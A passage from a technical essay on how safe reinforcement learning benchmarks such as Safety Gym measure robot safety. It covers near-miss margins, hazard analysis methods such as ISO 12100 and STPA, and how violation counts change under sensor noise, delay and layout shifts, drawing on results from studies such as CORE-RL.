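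*Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018), by contrast, concludes that nearly all workplace accidents have a common underlying cause. It found that in every job category it considered, accidents become rarer as severity increases, following a power law. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because a mixture of unrelated causes could also produce a power law. A breakdown of accidents by cause is more direct evidence.

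Near misses should predict accidents better when both have the same mechanism. For example, close passes between a robot and people should predict collisions with people better than they predict battery fires. This is narrower than the claim that near misses predict accidents in general, but it still covers collisions, the accidents that matter for a navigation benchmark.

### Traffic conflicts and crash rates

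Roads provide more data than mines. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto software, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. About 18 times as many road segments had hard braking as had reported crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for factors such as road type and ramps. At one freeway merge near San Francisco, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, and the site had over 80 crashes in ten years.

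Hard braking was linked to crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. An engineer who used one state's coefficient to predict crashes in the other would be badly wrong. The study also compares different stretches of road and finds more hard braking on the dangerous ones, whereas a robot test has to show which of two policies is more dangerous on the same stretch.

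Some researchers try to estimate the crash rate itself from conflicts. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that infers how often rare extremes occur from the pattern of milder ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, took the lowest time to collision in each conflict and reversed its sign, so that larger values are more dangerous and zero is a crash. They kept the values above a threshold u and fitted a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to them. The probability that a conflict beyond the threshold ends in a crash is then

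R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes how spread out the values are and ξ how quickly the tail dies away. Scaling this up to a year gives a crash rate that uses no crash records.

The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds (u = −1.5) and σ = 0.4, a ξ of −0.2 means one conflict in 1,024 ends in a crash. At −0.25 the figure is one in 65,536, and at −0.3 crashes are impossible. Liu and colleagues obtained values of ξ across this whole range.

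They tested the method on five junctions in Leeds, using two kinds of simulated driver. One followed standard hand-written rules, and the other was a machine learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They simulated an hour at each junction five times.

With the learned drivers, the predicted crash rate fell within the 95% confidence interval for the real rate at all five junctions when the five runs were averaged, and at three when the conflicts were pooled. With the rule-based drivers, it fell outside the interval at every junction, and most of the fitted curves were invalid. The learned drivers' result is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the junctions had between one and eight crashes in three years and the intervals were therefore wide. A junction with one crash a year had an interval from 0.21 to 2.92. Still, the averaged predictions from the learned drivers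 missed the real rates by an average of 0.61 crashes a year, compared with 1.13 for a forecast of no crashes anywhere, which is what the rule-based drivers produced.

The learned drivers also crashed in the simulation, but those crashes were useless for prediction. Scaled up to a year, the counts were zero at three junctions and 1,752 and 47,304 at the other two. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many conflicts but hardly any crashes. A simulator that is roughly right about near misses can therefore be wildly wrong about collisions, so there is reason to log near misses even where a benchmark already counts collisions. This argument is limited because the rule-based drivers failed, and conflicts were informative only when the other road users behaved realistically. Safety Gym's Gremlins, which Ray and colleagues describe as simple moving objects, are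 not realistic models of pedestrians.

Researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to data from automated vehicles. Salah and colleagues describe two studies, from 2025 and 2026, that estimated crash risk from near misses in the vehicles' sensor data. The earlier one covered road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the later one added near misses with kerbs and barriers. Both estimate the risk along stretches of road and don't compare the safety of different vehicles' software. Mobile robots in hospitals and warehouses don't seem to have accident records comparable to those for mines and roads, so applying the link between near misses and accidents to these robots is still largely an extrapolation.

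*Simulating the Unseen* concludes that measures such as time to collision are reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying absolute risk, even for cars. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, there is no agreed threshold for danger, and the assumptions about the tail of the distribution are hard to verify. The paper still argues that crash prediction should learn from near misses, because crashes alone provide too little data. Ranking severity reliably may be enough for a benchmark, since its purpose is to rank policies.

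### Passing close on purpose

A small margin may be a sign of competence, since a skilled driver can get through a gap that would frighten a novice. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a trained driving policy with and without a safety filter in four simulated environments. The filter replaces any action whose predicted risk is too high. It cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007, but the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries also fell in all four environments, by about a third at the intersection. Ranking the two systems by minimum distance would therefore favor the unfiltered policy, even though its collision rate was about twelve times as high.

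A second measure, proximity risk, improved, falling by 70% at the intersection and by more than 96% elsewhere. But the filter chooses its replacement actions to minimise predicted proximity risk, so this drop mostly confirms that the filter works as designed.

Defenders of margins can answer that a gap means little unless it is compared with the errors it has to absorb. Robot B's single centimetre would be ample for a machine that measures distance to a tenth of a millimetre and reacts within a thousandth of a second, but it is dangerously small for one with ordinary sensors. The margin beside a person has to be larger than the one beside a pillar, because the person may step sideways. A benchmark can't account for the errors of every robot that might use a policy. But if it publishes the margins, an engineer who knows a robot's errors can make the comparison, which a violation count doesn't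 allow.

### Margins as training targets

Once an agent trains on a measure, a good score on it is weaker evidence of safety. Researchers already train on margins. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) penalizes each sampled point on the robot's working end that comes within a set distance of an obstacle, and the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the point's distance from the obstacle. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) derives a reward from temporal-logic rules. An agent trained to keep its distance will probably show large distances after training, even if it has learned to drive past people faster.

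The 47.9 mm clearance in Hao's experiment mainly shows that training worked, because the reward penalised smaller gaps. The evidence for robustness comes from the thicker pillars, which neither group had encountered in training. The general remedy is to train on one measure and test on another, or to test under conditions that training did not include. For example, an agent trained on distance could be tested on required deceleration. This becomes less effective if researchers start tuning their algorithms on the test measure as well.

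The objection also applies to violation counts. Every constrained algorithm in the Safety Gym results trained on the same cost that the benchmark used to score it. Adding a margin that the algorithm did not train on would make the evaluation more independent.

### What a benchmark could record now

A simulator tracks the position and velocity of every object at every time step. By default, Safety Gym produces the robot's simulated lidar (laser distance) readings by looping over the objects and working out where each one is, so it already does most of the arithmetic needed to measure near misses.

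| Measure | What the software would need to do |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Subtract the objects' sizes from the distances and keep the smallest gap |
| Time to collision, required deceleration | Combine the gap with the closing speed |
| Post-encroachment time | Note when the robot and a Gremlin occupy the same patch of floor |
| Robustness | Apply the rule to the saved positions and speeds |

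None of this requires extra physics simulation steps. The log should record gaps separately for each kind of object, because a narrow gap beside a vase matters less than one beside a Gremlin. It should also leave out objects that the robot is supposed to touch, such as the box in the Push task and the lit button in the Button task. For Hazards, the gap becomes negative once the robot is inside, so it also gives the depth of the violation.

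One benchmark suite, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), already comes close to doing this. In its tasks, a controller balances a pole on a cart or flies a simulated drone. Each constraint has the form c ≤ 0, where c depends on the system's state and the controller's action, and the software returns the value of c at every step. If c is −0.3, the system is within the limit by 0.3. The highest value of c over an episode, with its sign reversed, is the robustness of the rule "always satisfy this constraint".

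Tomashevskiy's and Hao's papers on safe learning both report minimum distances alongside collisions. Others use margins in the training cost. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a simulated car to swerve around obstacles on a slippery road. Its collision check computes a signed margin between the car and the obstacle. The training cost depends on a learned set of safe states, which accounts for how the situation could develop and how the car could still respond. The car can therefore incur a cost before any contact, once it leaves that set. Drives that stay inside the set have zero cost, however close they come to its edge.

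## Hazards that the cost function leaves out

A violation count includes only what someone wrote into the cost function, so a score of zero may mean that the policy behaved safely or that a rule is missing. In Safety Gym's level 1 Goal task, for example, a robot can knock the vase across the floor in every episode and still score zero, although the same behaviour counts as a violation in level 2.

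### What the benchmark elements cover

The rules for Safety Gym's five kinds of unsafe element all concern where the robot is or what it touches. Ji and colleagues added speed limits and another rule about position, which forbids the robot from crossing walls in the Circle tasks.

A delivery robot in a hospital can also pinch fingers in its lid, tip over, drop its load, catch fire while charging, block an exit or lose its wireless connection. People may lean on it, climb on it or step backwards into it while talking to someone else.

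Some of these hazards would be easy to add. The Car and Doggo robots can move in three dimensions, so a designer could write a cost for tipping over, though Point can't tip because the simulation confines it to a plane. A battery fire would be harder to add because it would need a model of the battery, and the policy might have little influence on it anyway. Defenders can fairly say that a benchmark for learning algorithms should leave out hazards that no policy can affect, but anyone who claims that a robot is safe has to account for those hazards too.

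*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) describes a risk assessment of a mobile robot for a particular site. Four dangers shared the highest risk score: the surprise effect, a vehicle or worker crushing the robot, unexpected component failure, and obstacles on the ground that stop the robot from deploying correctly. Safety Gym has at most two similar hazards, contact with a moving object and contact with an obstacle.

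### The 2019 argument about misspecification

Ray and colleagues anticipated the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the problem of writing a correct objective from the reward function to the cost function. Many researchers would rather learn objectives from human judgments, arguing that hand-written rules will omit some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage it.

Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgments too, so the two approaches are compatible. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety rules, such as not striking a human, easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. They support this with an argument about learning efficiency but did not test it.

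*SLAC* (2025) offers some evidence that safety rules transfer. It describes a method that trains a robot in simulation before the robot learns tasks in the real world. The same safety terms worked for every real-robot task and environment. They penalized large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force on the robot, though these penalties were part of the reward rather than a separate constraint.

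The same list also supports the critics, because none of the four penalties would apply to a robot that blocks a fire exit by parking gently in front of it.

A rule can apply fully in a new setting even if the set of rules is incomplete. "Do not strike a human" applies equally to a robot carrying linen and one carrying soup, but soup can also scald people, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule is also ambiguous about some accidents. If a nurse trips over a robot that has stopped in a dark corridor, the robot has arguably not struck anyone.

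Learning from human judgments doesn't fully solve this either, since people can only judge behaviour they are shown or think of. Larger rule sets help, but *MANIGUARD* (2026), which tests robot arms on six families of tasks against written safety rules, acknowledges that its rules do not cover every physical hazard. Inactivity also inflated its safety scores, as it can in Safety Gym. For policies with no training on its tasks, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety came from trials in which the robot never engaged with a task object.

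### Hazard analysis, step by step

Safety engineers look for hazards before they write rules. The general procedure for machinery is ISO 12100, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) by the International Organization for Standardization. Here is how it might apply to a hospital delivery robot:

1. **Define the limits.** The designer describes the intended use, the space and the machine's lifetime, along with any reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. The robot carries meals in a closed compartment, but staff will probably also stack boxes on its lid.
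2. **Identify hazards.** The designer lists possible sources of harm and the situations that expose people to them. With boxes on its lid, the robot could tip over when it brakes.
3. **Estimate the risk.** A falling robot could break someone's foot, and staff walk beside it all day.
4. **Evaluate the risk.** The designer decides whether it needs to be lower.
5. **Reduce it.** Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions. A sloping lid that won't hold a box is better than a label asking people not to put one there.

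The designer then repeats the process as necessary, because a protective measure can create or worsen another hazard. A robot tips forwards when its deceleration exceeds

a = g × l / h,

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, l is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If l is 25 cm and h is 60 cm, the robot can brake at up to 4.1 metres per second squared. If boxes on the lid raise the centre of mass to 1 metre, the limit falls to 2.5.

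Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It stops in 38 cm when empty but tips over with the boxes on top. Limiting its braking to 2 metres per second squared prevents the tipping but increases the stopping distance to 56 cm, so the robot may now hit someone. On the second pass, the designer might also reduce the speed to 1.2 metres per second, which shortens the stopping distance to 36 cm.

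Training a policy only on collision costs encourages it to brake as hard as it can. It could learn to avoid every collision with a pedestrian by braking so hard that it drops boxes on people's feet, and its recorded cost would still be zero.

A short hazard table for the robot might look like this. The last column refers to the kinds of rule found in Safety Gym.

| Event | Possible harm | Protective measure | Would a standard benchmark count it? |
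|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits a patient stepping out of a doorway | Fall, broken hip | Low speed near doors, protective stop | Yes, as contact with a Gremlin |
| Robot hits a glass cabinet | Cuts, damage | Obstacle detection | Yes, as contact with a Vase or Pillar |
| Robot drives over the top of a staircase | Crushing injury below | Physical barrier, drop sensor | Yes, if someone marks the edge as a Hazard |
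| Lid closes on fingers | Crushed finger | Limit on closing force | No |
| Robot tips over while braking | Broken foot | Sloping lid, limits on braking and speed | No |
| Hot drinks spill from the compartment | Burns | Sealed containers | No |
| Battery overheats while charging | Burns, smoke inhalation | Temperature cut-off, separate charging room | No |
| Robot loses its connection and stops in a fire exit | Delayed evacuation | Automatic move to a safe parking place | No |
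| Child climbs onto the robot | Fall | Weight sensor that stops the robot | No |

The benchmark would count three of the nine hazards. Those three matter because collisions may well be the most frequent accidents. But a perfect score on them is no evidence about the other six, which include fires and blocked exits that could harm many people at once.

ISO 12100 covers injury and damage to health but not damage to property, domestic animals or the environment, so an engineer who follows it strictly could omit the broken cabinet. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) calls the standard's procedures "quite generic" and says they don't address the specific challenges of robots. In practice the analysis often relies on expert knowledge and checklists, as *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) notes, so a team that has never worked in a hospital may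 not think of the boxes. The third draft of a revised standard, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out in July.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Traditional hazard analysis often starts from parts that might fail. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe accidents in which every part worked as its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could then shut off the descent engines. Engineers expected false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody included this in the software requirements. The software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

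System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to look for such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. Finally, they work out why each one might occur.

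There are four ways for a control action to be unsafe. For a delivery robot's stop command, they might be:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The robot keeps moving when a nurse steps out of a doorway |
| The controller gives it | The robot stops in a fire exit during an evacuation |
| The timing or order is wrong | The robot stops only after its front wheels have passed the top step |
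| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot releases its brakes on a ramp while someone is unloading it |

All four can happen even when every motor and sensor works. A benchmark with moving objects and no-go areas could count the missing stop and the late one. It would probably miss the stop in the fire exit, because stopping is safe almost everywhere else and the simulator doesn't include an evacuation.

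Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) wrote in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that, without a systematic review, it was unclear how effective and general the versions of STPA adapted for machine learning were. They proposed an extension that also looks for hazards introduced while engineers collect data and train the model.

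### Conditions nobody has identified

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. It distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming (ISO, 2022). A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor with too short a range. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do, such as the omission of an unusual road sign. A rule missing from a cost function is the same kind of gap.

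A system's shortcoming leads to dangerous behaviour only when something in the surroundings triggers it. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car and brake on an empty motorway. Engineers sort scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that the aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

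Engineers can test known scenarios directly. They have to search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk, for instance through long drives on varied roads. They may set a target such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. Meeting the target gives some evidence about how often unknown scenarios occur, but doesn't reveal what they are.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but robotics researchers have borrowed its categories. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes software that generates difficult situations for a mobile robot. In some, the way ahead was too narrow, so the robot had to reverse without a rear-facing laser scanner and could hit walls or obstacles. In others, obstacles clustered near the starting point left it stuck. Finding these scenarios moved them from the unknown hazardous area to the known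 one. The study treats getting stuck as a safety risk, on the assumption that the robot may oscillate and collide with something, but a violation count would register only the collision.

### Applying hazard analysis to learned policies

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) adapts STPA to a simulated delivery drone that flies through a forest. A neural network has no separate parts for an analyst to examine, so the paper divides the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. It lists four losses, ranging from injury to mission failure, and three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle, missing the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The drone must stay at least 25 cm from obstacles.

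They trained the policy for 20 million steps and then tested the obstacle avoidance phase under different conditions.

| Obstacles | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone broke the 25 cm rule even with one tree and no wind, but its 100% success rate does not show this. A violation count would have recorded it if the cost function included the rule. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most failures to the drone steering away too weakly, although it also sometimes steered too strongly in the 9 metre per second wind.

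They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its initial training, including wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems too generous, because about one attempt in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even in still air the drone entered a state that their own analysis lists as a hazard. The study also doesn't establish how much STPA contributed, since testing the drone in stronger wind without STPA would have exposed many of the same failures. They then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these changes worked.

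Other researchers have used hazard analysis to decide which rules a robot should have. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) starts with safety requirements for the whole system and its surroundings, assigns some of them to the learned component, and uses those to guide training and testing. The resulting evidence can support a safety case. A designer who worked this way could trace each term in a cost function back to a hazard and see which hazards had no term.

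*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a check on spoken-style commands before a robot carries them out. A language model examines each command at three levels (the task, the environment and the user) for four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). The categories are adapted from ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots. These 12 combinations prompt the model to check for hazards that a collision rule would miss, such as a task that exceeds the robot's safe operating limits. Coverage still depends on whether the model detects the danger in each combination.

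### Incomplete analyses and field reports

Defenders of the benchmarks can object that hazard analysis is never complete either. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every route to a loss. The nine-row table above, for instance, omits infection, although a robot that travels between wards could carry germs on its wheels.

The objection is correct, but an incomplete list of hazards is still useful. In its guidance on risk assessment, BIS, the Indian standards body, writes that the benefits come from "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results". A nurse who reads the table can point out that infection is missing, which would not be possible from a total of zero violations alone. Benchmark designers could get much of the same benefit by publishing a list of the hazards they considered, including those they chose not to simulate.

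Reports from real use reveal some of what analysts missed and can show that their estimates were wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to draw smoke away, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered that system.

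ISO 12100 lists accident history among the things a designer ideally needs to know. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the period after release, when manufacturers should watch for incidents in the field. A hospital could record each time its robot gets stuck, makes an emergency stop or needs someone to push it out of the way, even if nobody is hurt.

Field monitoring finds a hazard only after people have been exposed to it, and staff may report only the events that the form mentions, as mines did with roof falls. Monitoring can therefore add to analysis before release but can't replace it. If a patient's drip line catches on the robot, the hospital can add a row to its hazard table, and a benchmark designer can add a tube to the simulation and a term for pulling it to the cost function.

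## Violation rates when simulated conditions change

Even a cost function that covered every hazard would count violations only under the test conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues' delivery drone did much worse in strong wind than in still air, with the same policy and rules. The change in wind is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained or tested and those in which it later operates.

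### Kinds of distribution shift

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, define the term through a single time step. In state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′).

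A shift occurs when the rule that generates at least one factor changes. If an obstacle moves one cell every step, the scene keeps changing, but no shift occurs unless the obstacle starts to follow a different rule, such as moving at random.

| What changes | Example for a delivery robot | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Dust on the laser scanner distorts its readings | p(o \| s) |
| Actuation | A worn motor turns a wheel less than commanded | p(s′ \| s, a) |
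| Physics | The floor is wet or the load is heavy | p(s′ \| s, a) |
| Delay | Commands reach the wheels a tenth of a second late | No single factor |
| Layout | The ward rearranges its beds | p(s) at the start of an episode |

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for robust learning algorithms, lists delay separately because it doesn't fit neatly into any one part of the model. The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), can change too. For example, a neural network compressed to fit a robot's small onboard computer might choose slightly different actions. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested this kind of change.

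Safety Gym draws its random layouts by the same rule in training and testing, so by this definition they are not a shift. A good score shows that the policy can handle new layouts of the same kind. The sensors, motors, physics and timing stay as they were in training. In a 2021 comparison of safety benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues listed the initial state as the only uncertain condition in Safety Gym.

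### CORE-RL's combined failure measure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, tested trained policies under all five kinds of change. They designed the tests for a buyer who receives a policy as sealed software and can only feed it observations and see what it does. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: Ant with a speed limit (SafetyAnt), the level 1 Goal task with Car (SafetyCar), and the same Goal task with Point (SafetyPointGoal). For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms for ten million steps, then froze each policy and ran it for 10,000 episodes per condition.

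An episode counts as a failure if the robot misses its task or if its total cost exceeds 100. A policy passes if the results show, with 90% confidence, that its failure probability is at most 5%. Combining the two conditions prevents a policy from passing through inactivity. These are the results with nothing changed:

| Task | Algorithm | Missed the task | Cost over 100 | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
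| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
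| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The only two policies that passed were trained with TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyAnt and SafetyPointGoal. Plain TRPO would have passed on all three tasks if only task success had counted.

GS and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with an average cost limit of 25, but on SafetyAnt its cost exceeded 100 in four out of five episodes. This is surprising because Ji and colleagues reported an average cost of about 5 for the same algorithm, robot and type of task. GS and colleagues trained each policy from only one random seed, so this may have been a bad run. Their 10,000 episodes give a precise failure rate for that policy but much less information about the algorithm that produced it.

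### Fewer violations with noisy sensors

Next, GS and colleagues added random errors to the robot's sensor readings and to the commands sent to its motors. They scaled the errors to each signal's range, so at a level of 0.10, the errors have a standard deviation of a tenth of that range.

TRPO-Lagrangian no longer passed on SafetyPointGoal when sensor and actuator noise were both set to 0.10. Its failure rate rose from 2.9% to 68% of episodes. Sensor noise caused almost all of the increase, since the failure rate was 67% with sensor noise alone and 3.0% with actuator noise alone.

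In that case, the share of episodes over budget rose from 2.1% to 15.1%, so the violation count at least moved in the right direction. In other cases, the count fell as the policy broke down.

| Task and algorithm | Sensor noise | Missed the task | Cost over 100 | Failed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCar, PPO | none | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| SafetyCar, PPO | 0.10 | 80.7% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
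| SafetyCar, PPO-Lagrangian | none | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| SafetyCar, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.10 | 87.8% | 20.4% | 90.0% |
| SafetyAnt, PPO | none | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| SafetyAnt, PPO | 0.05 | 85.7% | 0.0% | 85.7% |

The PPO car committed fewer violations when its sensors got worse, but it also stopped reaching its goal in four out of five episodes, which may be why it crossed fewer Hazards. Noise also reversed the ranking of the two algorithms on SafetyCar. Without noise, PPO-Lagrangian went over budget about a fifth as often as PPO, but with noise it went over budget more often than PPO. It had learned to avoid Hazards using accurate readings, and this apparently helped little once the readings were wrong.

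The change was even larger on SafetyAnt, where sensor noise of 0.05 eliminated over-budget episodes for all four algorithms, including plain PPO, which had gone over budget in nearly every episode without noise. The robot could barely walk, so it seldom moved fast enough to exceed the speed limit. A real four-legged robot that stumbles could fall on someone, but the cost function has no term for that.

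The combined measure reveals the problem on SafetyCar but not on SafetyAnt, where PPO's overall failure rate also fell, from 99.1% to 85.7%. The policy had exchanged one kind of failure for another, and the two may not be equally bad. A robot that stops when it loses its sensors and one that drives into a group of people each count as one failure, so readers also need the separate columns, which GS and colleagues provide.

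The task criterion is also lenient enough that a robot could meet it after losing most of its usefulness. With both kinds of noise at 0.10, PPO's average return on SafetyPointGoal was about 2, compared with 26 when only the actuators were noisy, yet it still counted as completing the task in 66% of episodes.

### Delay, physics and layout

GS and colleagues tested the other changes on SafetyCar only. They delayed every command by up to five time steps, scaled the mass and friction by 0.75 or 1.25, and made layout changes they labelled "mild" or "hard".

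| Condition on SafetyCar | PPO: missed / over 100 | PPO-Lagrangian: missed / over 100 | TRPO-Lagrangian: missed / over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% / 19.5% | 10.1% / 3.7% | 1.6% / 3.0% |
| Delay of 5 steps | 0% / 12.4% | 12.7% / 3.7% | 1.6% / 2.6% |
| Friction 25% lower | 0% / 18.3% | 14.5% / 3.9% | 1.8% / 2.9% |
| Mass 25% higher | 0% / 19.7% | 10.5% / 3.7% | 1.6% / 3.1% |
| "Mild" layout change | 0% / 90.9% | 61.6% / 1.5% | 14.1% / 4.8% |
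| "Hard" layout change | 0% / 68.3% | 45.7% / 3.8% | 11.1% / 4.7% |

Delay reduced PPO's violations without making it fail its task. The delayed robot may have passed fewer Hazards because it reached fewer targets. TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell by a fifth with a five-step delay, which fits this explanation.

Changes in mass and friction had little effect on how often the robots exceeded their safety budget, but lower friction made PPO-Lagrangian fail its task more often. Even when the physics varied randomly by up to 50% between episodes, TRPO-Lagrangian's overall failure rate was only 5.3%.

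Changing the layout mattered far more. All these policies had trained on millions of steps of random layouts, yet PPO went over budget in 91% of episodes when the rule for generating layouts changed. PPO-Lagrangian went over budget less than half as often as before but missed its task six times as often, so its violation count improved while it became much less useful. The labels "mild" and "hard" are also a poor guide to difficulty, since the "mild" change was worse for all three policies.

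The pass and fail verdicts for TRPO-Lagrangian on this task deserve little weight. The main text of *CORE-RL* describes the policy as unreliable under delay, but in the appendix the policy passes in seven of nine delayed conditions and fails with no delay. Passing required a failure rate below about 4.5% of episodes. In three separate tests with nothing changed, the policy's failure rates were 4.59%, 4.60% and 4.81%. A policy this close to the threshold can pass or fail by chance, so these results show no clear effect of delay.

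### How the budget affects the verdict

A budget of 100 lets the robot spend a tenth of the episode in violation, four times the limit used in training. GS and colleagues also recalculated their TRPO-Lagrangian results with other budgets. The table shows the highest failure probability compatible with the results on SafetyPointGoal, averaged over nine noise settings.

| Budget per episode | Small bounded errors | Gaussian noise |
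|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47.5% | 57.9% |
| 50 | 19.9% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 37.5% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 32.3% |

The small errors barely affected this policy, so the middle column is close to its ordinary behaviour. With a budget of 25, the policy would have failed by a wide margin. This is possible because training limited the average cost, while *CORE-RL* applies its budget to every episode. The policy's average cost was 29.3, so it would also have narrowly failed the usual benchmark test.

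The last column levels off at about 32% because a 1,000-step episode can't accumulate a cost above 1,000, so every remaining failure is a missed task. Most failures under Gaussian noise were therefore missed tasks, which relaxing the budget could not remove.

### Disturbances in earlier benchmarks

Before *CORE-RL*, researchers were already disturbing simulated robots to test their safety. Yuan and colleagues' *safe-control-gym* can add noise, a sudden lasting change or a brief jolt to the commands or measurements of a simulated cart or drone. It can also vary the robot's mass and dimensions at random and push it with external forces such as wind. Researchers save the settings in a file so that others can repeat the test. Because the software also reports safety margins, a researcher could see how a gust of wind reduces the margin before it causes any violation.

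Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, extended this approach to more than 60 tasks, with separate modules that disturb what the agent observes, what it does and how the environment behaves. They tested two safe learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a simulated two-legged walker. In one experiment they added noise to the robot's actions, and in the other to the cost signal the agent received. The second experiment is unusual, and it is useful because a real robot has to detect its own violations with imperfect sensors. CRPO's performance degraded quickly under both disturbances. PCRPO still performed well, and even did better with noise than without it.

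However, the noise was present in training as well as testing. These experiments therefore show how well an algorithm learns in a noisy environment, while *CORE-RL* shows what happens to a trained policy when the environment changes. A hospital that buys a trained robot faces the second situation. PCRPO's improvement still suggests that exposing the agent to disturbances during training could help.

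### Robustness to one change but not another

Training with disturbances helps only if it includes the right ones. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for algorithms that control robots from camera images, estimating some of the figures from graphs. On tasks with a robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost 24% of its success rate after a small change in colours and 30% after a large one. It lost 17% after a small change in the camera's position and angle, but 81% after a large one.

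Even changes to the same factor can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, a method called SRM lost 3% of its return under slightly different weather and 86% on unfamiliar road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify both as changes to the initial state. They conclude that researchers should name the changes they tested and claim robustness only to those.

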